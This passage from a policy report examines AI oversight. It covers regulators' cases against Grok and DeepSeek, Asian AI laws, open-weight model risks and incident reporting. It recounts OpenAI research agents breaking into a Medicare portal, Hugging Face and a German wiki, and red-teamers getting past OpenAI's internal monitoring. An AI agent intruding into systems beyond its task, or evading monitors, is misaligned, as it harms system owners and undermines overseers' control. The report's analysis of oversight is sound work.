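| Britain (Ofcom) | Online Safety Act | Letter on 5 January, investigation on 12 January | No provisional decision |
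| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Order to keep documents in early January, proceedings on 26 January | No decision |
| Canada (privacy commissioner) | Privacy law | Investigation on 15 January | Breach found in June, advice to suspend refused |

Canada's regulator published a reasoned finding within five months but couldn't enforce it, while the two regulators that can impose very large fines hadn't reached one. Two American states, Oregon and Virginia, have also taken action, suing SpaceX under their consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *Two states sue SpaceX over sexually explicit Grok deepfakes*. The company replied that people who made such images had deliberately broken its terms.

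### DeepSeek in Italy and South Korea

A year earlier, two countries had used data-protection law to restrict a chat app from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The free app had become popular around the world in January 2025. On 28 January, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, why, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek answered that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January, the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. By then the app had disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores.

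South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission got further because DeepSeek cooperated. The company appointed a local representative, admitted that it had paid too little attention to Korean law and suspended new downloads on 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open. In April the commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' data, including what they typed into the chat, to companies in China and the United States without their consent. DeepSeek stopped transferring the messages, revised its privacy policy and returned to the app stores on 28 April.

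Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, took two days to issue an order against DeepSeek because it could act on an unsatisfactory reply without first studying the model. South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission took longer, but it learned where the data went and got the company to change its practice. DeepSeek's wish to return to the Korean market probably mattered as much as the commission's legal powers.

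Regulators applied privacy law to DeepSeek because of what users typed in, and to Grok because of what the model produced. Both cases depended on personal data. If a foreign model helps a criminal write malicious software, there may be no personal data involved, and a privacy regulator would have little to investigate.

### AI laws in South Korea and Japan

South Korea has since adopted a law that deals with capable models directly, the AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026. It also applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Companies must tell people when a product uses generative AI and label what it produces. Developers of the largest models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and maintain a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. The threshold for these developer duties is 10^26 FLOP of training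 compute, the same as California's, and a model must also meet conditions on how advanced it is and how seriously it could affect people.

South Korea requires foreign companies above a certain size, such as those averaging a million daily users there, to appoint a local representative. This gives officials someone in the country to whom they can send questions and orders, which addresses a problem Italy had with DeepSeek. South Korea's science ministry can investigate suspected violations and order a company to stop or correct them.

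South Korea's maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year, so none is likely before late January 2027. The grace period gives small companies time to learn the rules, but the largest developers hardly need it, since most already publish safety policies. An order to change a service would matter far more to them than the fine.

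Japan's AI law, which came fully into force in September 2025, mainly promotes research and use, and it imposes no fines. Businesses must cooperate with government measures, and the government must study cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give companies guidance. When the Grok images spread, Japan's Cabinet Office asked X to improve its safeguards, and the responsible minister, Kimi Onoda, said the government would consider every option, including legal ones.

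Supporters of Japan's reliance on guidance say that detailed rules would soon be out of date and might discourage companies in a country that has been slow to adopt AI. Guidance can work well on a Japanese company that deals with the same ministry every year, but it is less likely to influence a foreign developer with few staff in Japan. If that developer ignored it, officials would have to turn to other laws, such as those on privacy or defamation, which may not cover the problem.

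### Testing without powers in Britain

The AI Security Institute, part of Britain's technology ministry, has probably examined more frontier models than any other public body outside the United States. Its own researchers test models, including Claude Mythos, for abilities such as carrying out cyberattacks, often before release.

Developers voluntarily give the UK's AI Security Institute access to their models. They get expert criticism and don't risk a penalty for what the testers find. But the institute can't demand access to a model, delay its release or order a fix. If it discovered that a model already in use could be tricked into attacking hospitals, it could tell the developer, warn ministers and perhaps publish the result. Ofcom couldn't take over the case unless the fault fell under the Online Safety Act, and most such faults wouldn't.

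Britain's Labour government came to office in 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. Its September 2026 update on AI policy listed no bill on frontier models. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. A law could give the institute a legal right to the access it has now, but developers might then share only what the law required, which could be less than they now share informally.

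### What governments tell one another

An agent that escapes a company's control can attack computers in another country within minutes, and the government there may not know whether the attack is a company's accident or the work of a hostile state. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China's statement calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

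If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead of Hugging Face in July, such a channel would have let American officials explain that a test had gone wrong. But the officials would have had to find out first, which in July would have taken at least a week. Neither government is known to have committed to reporting particular kinds of incidents or to reporting by a deadline. The channel doesn't require developers to report anything either.

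Countries can't combine their AI incident reports if each country records different facts. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, proposed a common format with 29 items, including what happened, who was harmed and which AI system was involved. An authority that used it could compare a report from Seoul with one from Paris without first checking whether both countries define "incident" the same way.

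The OECD also runs a public monitor that collects incidents from news articles. OECD's *Indonesia Blocks Grok AI Over Harmful Deepfake Content* (2026) classifies the case as an incident rather than a hazard because people had already been harmed. The page marks this explanation as AI-generated. The monitor can follow a scandal like Grok's in almost real time, but it misses events that journalists haven't heard of, including those that developers report confidentially to California or the European Commission. The common format could help with these if authorities adopted it and agreed to share what they receive, but the OECD can't require governments to do either, and companies don't have to report to the OECD.

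## What can be overseen once a model's weights are public?

Malaysia could block Grok, and the US Commerce Department could stop Fable 5, because a known company controlled the computers each model ran on. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model's parameters, also called weights, can run it on their own computers.

Suppose a developer publishes a model in March and learns in May that criminals are using it to write ransomware. The developer can delete the file from the download site and publish a safer version. But it never sees the requests people send to their own copies, so it can't identify the criminals or ban them, and it can't make anyone delete the March version. The download includes the model's training to refuse harmful requests, but not the filters on the developer's servers. People who have the weights can often undo that training easily, according to the UK AI Security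 Institute's analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

### Who can still watch, act and account?

Hosting companies can do much of the oversight. The largest open-weight models need expensive machines. A model with 2.4 trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 1.2 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer's graphics card holds. Many people therefore rent access from a host. If the host offers the model through an API, it receives every request and can run classifiers and keep logs, as the developer of a closed model does. A cloud company that only rents out the machines knows who pays for them but doesn't normally see the model's output.

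Download sites can count downloads, but they can't see how people use the files. Operators that run their own copies have the logs of that use. If a criminal runs a private copy, the police may learn of it only from a victim or a seized computer. Smaller models are easier for criminals to run privately, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match frontier models' performance within a year.

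Companies can also restrict a model on their own services. A host can ban a customer or stop offering the model, a download site can delete the file, and an app store can remove an app built on the model. But a customer who loses access at one host can go to another. Orders against the developer also don't stop others from running copies of the model. When Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, an Italian firm could still run DeepSeek's weights on its own servers.

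Accounting is the weakest of the three tasks. A bank that uses an open-weight model still answers to its customers and supervisors. But the developer can report only the incidents it hears about, and neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires hosts to report on the models they run. If criminals run a private copy, there may be nobody to account for it. Investigators who find malicious code may not be able to tell which model wrote it.

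### Who hosts the leading Chinese models?

In July 2026, the five most used models on OpenRouter were all open-weight models from Chinese companies, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Their developers were Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu).

Much of this use may not involve Chinese companies' computers. Epoch AI's table of tested models includes versions of Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from Fireworks, and of GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking from Together, both American hosting companies. An expert quoted in Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* expected large platforms such as Databricks to offer Kimi K3 too. He said that Chinese developers are short of computing power, and that publishing weights lets them benefit from other companies' machines. Liao, in *China AI System #4*,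 infers that overseas use of Chinese models probably runs on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, but none of these sources gives figures for how much of this use each host handles.

If American hosts carry most of this traffic, American authorities have more influence over how people use Chinese models than one might expect. They could require hosts to check customers or report misuse, and would not need the Chinese government's help to do so.

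### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI estimated on 29 May that the most capable open-weight models had lagged behind the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The estimate uses an index that combines results from many tests, on which the average gap was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

For cyberattacks, UK AISI measured a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released in February. In one of its longer tests, a 32-step attack on a simulated network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier.

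The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached the same result for GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, but found its overall abilities closest to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

| Measurement | Open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability, May 2026 | Average of the leading models | 4 months |
| CAISI, general ability, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
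| UK AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, long cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Almost 7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber ability, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

These gaps come from different tests, so the larger figure for October doesn't prove that closed models have pulled ahead. UK AISI considers its results on long attacks weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. The simulated networks also had no defenders, so the results don't show what GLM-5.2 could do to a well-defended company. The researchers made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so the measured gap may be slightly too large.

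The institute also cautions that its results don't predict whether open-weight models will match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Moonshot's Kimi K3 hadn't done so by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put it significantly below the newest closed models but above GLM-5.2, according to The Decoder.

Its successor, Kimi-K3.1 Pro, seems to have come much closer to Mythos 5. The Chinese company Moonshot published the model's weights on 5 November, and Colville reports that it scored only three percentage points below Mythos 5 on an important cybersecurity benchmark. One benchmark isn't enough to show that the two models are almost equally dangerous. But Anthropic at first restricted Mythos 5 to a few partners, whereas anyone can now download Kimi-K3.1 Pro.

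A gap of a few months between closed and open-weight models gives defenders some time to use the closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without monitoring. But a fix can help attackers if it is published before users receive it. In October, researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to study security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. From these fixes, the model produced working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each.

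### What the rules require of open-weight developers

The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from writing technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the models. Those outside the EU also don't need to appoint a representative there. All of these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

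To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, and must also publish information about the model's design and use. Under the Commission's guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use doesn't qualify.

An open-weight model loses the EU's exemption if it is classed as a systemic risk, but the compute threshold can miss capable models. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's threshold of 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP but scores lower on Epoch's index, at 142 compared with 148 for Kimi K2.5. The EU therefore presumes systemic risk only for the lower-scoring model. The Commission could still designate Kimi K2.5 as a systemic risk, but even then, an order to withdraw it could remove it only from download sites and hosts, not from private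 computers.

SB 53 has no exemption for open-weight models, but in October no released Chinese model was thought to have used enough training compute for the law to apply.

According to Colville, the automatic licence in China's export proposal would give officials a record of each open-weight release of a restricted model, much as automatic licences for goods let them monitor trade. The proposal does not make the licence depend on a safety test. The current registration form has a question about exports without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases.

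The proposal could also give developers a reason to publish large models before the rules are final, according to ChinaTalk, because it wouldn't cover technology that is already public. The proposed ban on AI that writes malicious code could do more for safety than the automatic licence, because no licence would be available for such AI. The final text will determine whether the ban covers a general model that happens to be very good at hacking.

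Chinese leaders have not decided how far to restrict open releases. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Xi Jinping, in a July speech, called both for encouraging open source and for keeping AI secure and controllable.

### The case for a stricter test before release

A developer that releases a closed model too early can add a filter or withdraw it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. After an open-weight release, the developer can't undo the mistake, so it makes sense to demand stronger evidence of safety beforehand. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that a risk assessment should determine how openly a developer releases a model, with several levels between fully closed and fully open. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument against both banning open models and exempting them from duties to reduce risk.

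Such a test has to assume that users will remove the safeguards. DeepSeek adopted this approach in a policy it published on 3 December. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that the company will test every model it plans to open without the filters on its servers. The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with existing ones:

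- **L1:** The model is weaker than the best open-weight model. DeepSeek can publish it after the ordinary safety tests.
- **L2:** It equals or beats the best open-weight model but not the best closed one. DeepSeek must analyse the risk further, and an internal ethics committee must approve the release.
- **L3:** It equals or beats the best closed model. DeepSeek can publish the weights only if its analysis shows a sufficient safety margin.

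The comparison is reasonable for a single release, since a second model with the same abilities gives attackers little they don't already have. But the standard loosens whenever anyone publishes a stronger model. A model whose cyber abilities would have required the committee's approval in October might count as L1 in December, after Moonshot released Kimi-K3.1 Pro. A fixed limit, such as whether the model can carry out a certain attack unaided, wouldn't loosen. DeepSeek also documents the safety margin internally, so outsiders can't easily check it.

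Developers can allow time for testing by offering a model through their own service before publishing the weights. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 during the 11 days it was available before its planned open release. In August, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A two-week delay may be long enough to measure a danger, but it is probably too short to remove it.

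Removing a dangerous capability during training is also difficult. Moonshot filtered dangerous cyber material out of Kimi-K3.1 Pro's training data, which it says lowered the model's cyber score by 9.5 percentage points. The model still scored 81 on the company's internal test, compared with 33 for its predecessor. According to Colville, Moonshot concluded that better general coding data had also improved the model's hacking.

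In the United States, a compulsory test could also face a constitutional challenge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and advises building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

### How well the replies hold up

Supporters of open models reply that outside scrutiny makes AI safer, and there is some evidence for this. Cohere Labs found that a locally run Qwen model very occasionally tried to send a line of text to an Alibaba server. According to Colville, other security companies reproduced the behaviour on their own copies, and each concluded it was more likely an accident than a deliberate back door. With a closed model, they would have depended on the developer for access to the weights. But finding a fault doesn't repair the copies already in use, and the case doesn't show that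 open-weight models are safer overall.

The claim that open models reduce dependence on a few firms has stronger support. Fable 5's foreign customers lost it overnight, which can't happen to a hospital that runs its own copy of a model. Open models can also be much cheaper. In UK AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. According to an essay in Just Security, many governments and universities can't afford to rely entirely on expensive closed systems. Canada's 2026 AI strategy also presents open-source AI as an alternative to dependence on a few suppliers, according to The Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026). Users of open models still depend on a small group of developers for better versions.

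The third reply is that most harm passes through hosted services, where someone can stop it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse. That is plausible for spam, fraud and fake images, since most people who make them don't have a data centre. But there is no public count of harm from hosted and private copies. OpenRouter's rankings can't fill the gap because they count only use through OpenRouter. A careful attacker also has good reason to avoid any host that keeps logs.

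The best-known cases of misuse, such as the GTG-1002 campaign and the images made with Grok, involved closed models. This is only weak evidence that open-weight models cause less harm, because Anthropic discovered GTG-1002 by monitoring its own service, and no company monitors private copies of open-weight models in the same way.

The case for a stricter test is therefore strongest when one private copy of a model is enough to cause serious harm, such as by helping with a biological weapon or a major cyberattack. The case is weaker for a fault like excessive flattery, which does most of its damage in popular services whose operators can change the instructions or the model.

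Hosts matter under either policy, and some American proposals could make them less useful. Lawfare describes talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have warned against broad restrictions. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. If liability made American hosts drop Chinese models, some customers would move to hosts abroad or run the weights themselves, and American authorities would see less of how the models were used. If only hosts that ignored clear signs of misuse were liable, hosts would have a reason to monitor their customers and keep offering the models.

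## Does oversight after release find and fix problems?

Companies rarely publish how many faults they find and repair before anyone outside notices, so researchers have to judge oversight mainly by the failures that became public. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) compared 480 of these failures with three sets of rules: the EU's AI Act, the EU's data-protection law (the GDPR), and NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework.

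### What 480 recorded incidents show

The incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses involving all kinds of AI. It held 1,365 records when the researchers used it, and they kept the 1,123 from 2020 to 2026 that were about oversight of systems in use. They then removed deliberate misuse and pure misinformation, which left 568 records, and scams, impersonation and copyright disputes, which left 480. The sample therefore excludes attacks like the GTG-1002 campaign.

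Software then searched the reports for keywords. Words such as "recall" or "shutdown", for example, counted as evidence that a company had withdrawn a system. For each rule that applied, the incident was labelled compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

| What the researchers looked for | Source of the rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of the system in use | AI Act, Article 72 | No evidence in 77.1% of incidents |
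| A formal report of a serious incident | AI Act, Article 73 | No evidence in 82.9% of the incidents it applied to |
| Continuous monitoring | NIST framework | Evidence in 9.4% |
| Recall, suspension or removal | NIST framework | Evidence in 57.5% |
| An assessment of data-protection risks | GDPR, Article 35 | Evidence in 0.4% |

Companies seem to have withdrawn systems far more often than they monitored them. According to Mumtaz and colleagues, companies usually withdrew systems after the harm had happened and under outside pressure.

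The figures don't show how often companies broke the law. The two AI Act duties concern high-risk systems and won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, and many of the incidents are older than the Act. A news story about a faulty hiring tool may also leave out whether its maker had a monitoring plan. Of the 219 incidents the GDPR applied to, 92.2% lacked enough public evidence for a verdict. The 0.4% figure is especially doubtful because the paper's table of coding rules doesn't explain how the researchers looked for these assessments.

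Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 of the 480 incidents, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits revealed the other 456. The study rated 87.5% of the incidents that companies detected as at least partly compliant with the AI Act's monitoring rule, compared with 5.3% of the rest.

This comparison is partly circular. The researchers used how an incident was discovered as one sign of monitoring, so incidents that companies found themselves were likely to score well from the start. They acknowledge two other weaknesses: the sample of 24 is small, and well-run companies may be better at both monitoring and everything else.

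Companies may also miss far fewer than 95% of their faults, because the database leaves out those they find and fix privately. If they had found 10,000 faults and privately fixed all but 24, they would have found about 96% of all the faults, but the database would still show 24 incidents found by companies and 456 found by others. The 10,000 is hypothetical, and nobody knows the real number.

By contrast, in a study of generative AI cloud services, people reported 38.3% of the incidents, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). Automated monitors therefore seem to have caught most of them, but they may be much better at detecting slowdowns than bad medical advice.

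### Near misses and repeated failures

Counts of incidents also depend on the definition of an incident. Suppose a bank's AI agent prepares 1,000 payments to the wrong people and an employee stops them just before they go out. The AI Incident Database could record this, because its definition includes "near harm". The OECD's definition of an incident and the AI Act's definition of a serious incident both require actual harm, so neither would include it. California's definition, which New York has adopted, covers a few events that haven't yet hurt anyone, but it wouldn't cover this one.

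Leaving out near misses loses useful evidence, since the employee might miss the same fault next time. Sidhu and colleagues point out that established high-risk fields systematically collect reports of near misses, but no widely used system does so for AI.

It is also unclear how to count a repeated failure. If a chatbot gives the same dangerous advice to 12,000 people, that could be one incident or 12,000. The choice affects comparisons between companies and can affect fines when a law sets a penalty for each violation.

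### Obstacles that NIST found

Rao and colleagues drew on the NIST workshops and the research literature to collect reasons why monitoring fails. The bank would encounter several of these problems if it tried to investigate its misdirected payments.

The evidence would be scattered, because the bank's app, the software firm's agent, the cloud host and the payment system may each keep separate logs, and somebody would have to match them up. Matching them gets harder when several agents work together, because delays between the agents make it impossible to record what all of them are doing at the same instant.

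The bank might also not know what to compare the logs with. Workshop participants wanted a baseline for normal performance and a threshold for intervening, but complained that there were few reliable sets of correct answers to test against. The bank can check a payment against the account number on the invoice, but there may be no similar record of what a good answer to a lonely user would have been.

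Even if the bank found the cause, it would have little reason to tell anyone. Participants described a lack of incentives to report incidents, and according to the literature, companies also fear lawsuits and the loss of trade secrets. There is no central body to report to, and each incident database uses its own criteria. One participant didn't know where to report a problem with a model's behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw.

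Monitoring also costs money, particularly for agents on long tasks, so some participants thought organisations might avoid it. These are opinions rather than measurements, but some of the same problems appeared in 2026, when an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website.

### The agent on the Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. The agent was supposed to use published statistics but had trouble finding them. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

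The portal gives researchers access to aggregated data. The agent found that it could make the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface, without an account or password. It ran commands, read internal files and wrote files to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

The agent had not been released. The statement reproduced in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) describes it as an experimental model for internal use only, which OpenAI didn't intend to release and ran without the full safeguards of its public products. According to OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the event occurred "during internal training and evaluation". The Hugging Face breach in July also arose in testing.

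The case is therefore only indirect evidence about oversight of released models. It is still useful, because a customer's agent with web access could make the same mistake, and because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about its response. Together with the other accounts, they give this timeline in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
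|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the United States) | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline | 88 |
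| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government tells the public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologises at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI thus took up to 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to report it. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told the hearing that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it was better to warn people with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

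Australian officials were slow too. OpenAI's message went to an inbox for security tips from the public and sat unread for almost 36 hours. The agency rated the incident as low impact, and a brief for the minister stated that it had no regulatory implications. Services Australia didn't contact the country's AI Safety Institute until the minister's office asked about it on 19 September.

The agency's own security had missed the intrusion in June, and Kwon agreed that it might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The government's investigation will also examine why its systems didn't detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

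The accounts of the damage also changed. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. In its statement of 28 September, it listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. On 24 September, the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the agents' contact with three other government websites appeared to be entirely normal, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Four days later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had used an exposed access key to query a health reporting system in Victoria, though it was unclear how much of the information was meant to be accessible.

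These differences may simply reflect new findings. But anyone who had relied on the first accounts would have underestimated what the agents did.

### Would a reporting rule have helped?

Australia was still considering a mandatory reporting regime for AI-related cyber incidents in October. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, the rules in other places would have set these deadlines, had they applied:

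| Rule | First report due | Why it probably didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act: 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 15 August | It takes effect in 2027 and uses California's definition |
| EU Code of Practice: 5 days after learning of a serious cyber breach | 17 August | The model was unreleased and the portal was outside the EU |
| California's SB 53: 15 days after discovery | 27 August | Nobody was hurt, and no public account suggests a catastrophic risk |

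Even the latest of these dates was two weeks before OpenAI's email. But all three deadlines start when the developer knows about the incident, so they could have shortened only the 29 days between discovery and notice. The reports would have gone to officials in New York, Brussels or California, while the flaw was on a server in Australia. A more useful rule would also make the developer warn the organisation whose computers its model had entered.

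A deadline that started when the event happened would be unfair if the developer couldn't reasonably have known about it. A law could instead require developers to check their agents' internet activity within a set time. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare breach and alerted staff immediately. It has also blocked live internet access in these research environments, so models see stored copies of web pages.

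Some evidence suggests that OpenAI now reacts faster. Kwon said it had alerted the New South Wales government to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Searching old records is slower and expensive. OpenAI is reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The review covers about 50 petabytes of data, uses around 7,000 processors and costs more than $500,000 a day. By October, the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents.

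Anthropic told the same hearing that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar cases involving Australian government websites, a claim outsiders had no way to check.

### Who checks the developers' accounts?

Much of what the public knows about the Medicare breach comes from OpenAI's own logs, but the company doesn't always volunteer such information. Earlier in 2026, a swarm of its agents took over a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had reported it, according to Fortune (2026). Unnamed employees said executives had pressed them to keep quiet, while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In a statement quoted by CTech, the company said the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

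Several groups could check a developer's account, but they differ in what they can see and who pays them:

| Who checks | What they can see | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Potentially all logs, models and staff | The developer |
| Outside auditors | Whatever the contract or a law opens to them | Usually the developer |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools and staff, within agreed limits | The developer or the evaluator's own funders |
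| Government institutes | What developers offer, or what a law lets officials demand | Taxpayers |
| Independent researchers | The product that customers use, or published weights | Universities, donors or rewards for finding flaws |
| Employees who report problems | Whatever they see in their work | The developer, as their employer |

Internal auditors, employees who check other teams' work, can see the most, and OpenAI's review shows that an internal search can find intrusions the victims had missed. But their employer decides what to publish. One participant in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust companies' internal checks after so many compliance failures.

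Outside reviewers have found weaknesses in developers' own risk reports. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of its models automating research and development. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees because most of its tests had become too easy to be informative. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the survey was so small. This criticism doesn't mean that the models were dangerous.

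In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring by trying to get past it, and had found a number of new vulnerabilities. This is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's assurance that its monitoring would now catch a breach like the one in Australia.

METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it access to models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. A developer that dislikes the results could therefore make the next evaluation harder by restricting that access. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from tests about how a model will behave in other settings, a weakness that outside tests share with developers' own.

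Government institutes don't depend on developers for money, though some still need their consent to test models. Officials may also keep their findings secret, as the dispute over Fable 5 showed.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a company for weeks or months, so they can trace a problem through the company's records and question the staff involved. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to bring in such evaluators and give them access like an employee's, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same.

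The terms were soon in dispute. As late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. The companies feared that evaluators might carry trade secrets to competitors. That is a real risk, but outsiders may need some of the details a company considers secret to judge a danger.

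Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already ran a joint business group with Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial ties.

Anthropic later gave six METR researchers much broader access. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. Anthropic can't block their reports, but it can ask them to remove certain information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified.

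On 16 November, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with four organisations:

- **Apollo Research** has six people working there for four months. They will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- **METR** is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.
- **Transluce** is spending six weeks assessing the quality and coverage of the company's own alignment tests.
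- **Goodfire** is studying the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers improve them.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that OpenAI hasn't kept Altman's promise. The evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, can talk only to certain staff, and won't check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. OpenAI presents the work as a first phase, and Transluce expects a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

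These assessments are also limited as a check on released models. OpenAI's first agreements focus on training and internal use, where the Medicare and Hugging Face incidents began. The assessments could help prevent another breach of that kind, but they don't directly examine how well the company detects misuse by customers or how it responds to customer complaints.

### Reports from researchers and staff

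Independent researchers can test a released model without special access from the developer. But they may not know where to report what they find, since a security team that deals with software flaws may have no procedure for a chatbot that encourages delusions. Someone also has to read reports promptly, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia showed.

Employees can report things that no outsider could find, but they have more to lose. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were actually fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

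Companies need rules about confidential information, and outsiders can't tell from the public statements whether these dismissals were justified. But if employees think talking to an evaluator could get them fired, the evaluator will learn less. The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 may not help someone who tells a private evaluator instead of the authorities.

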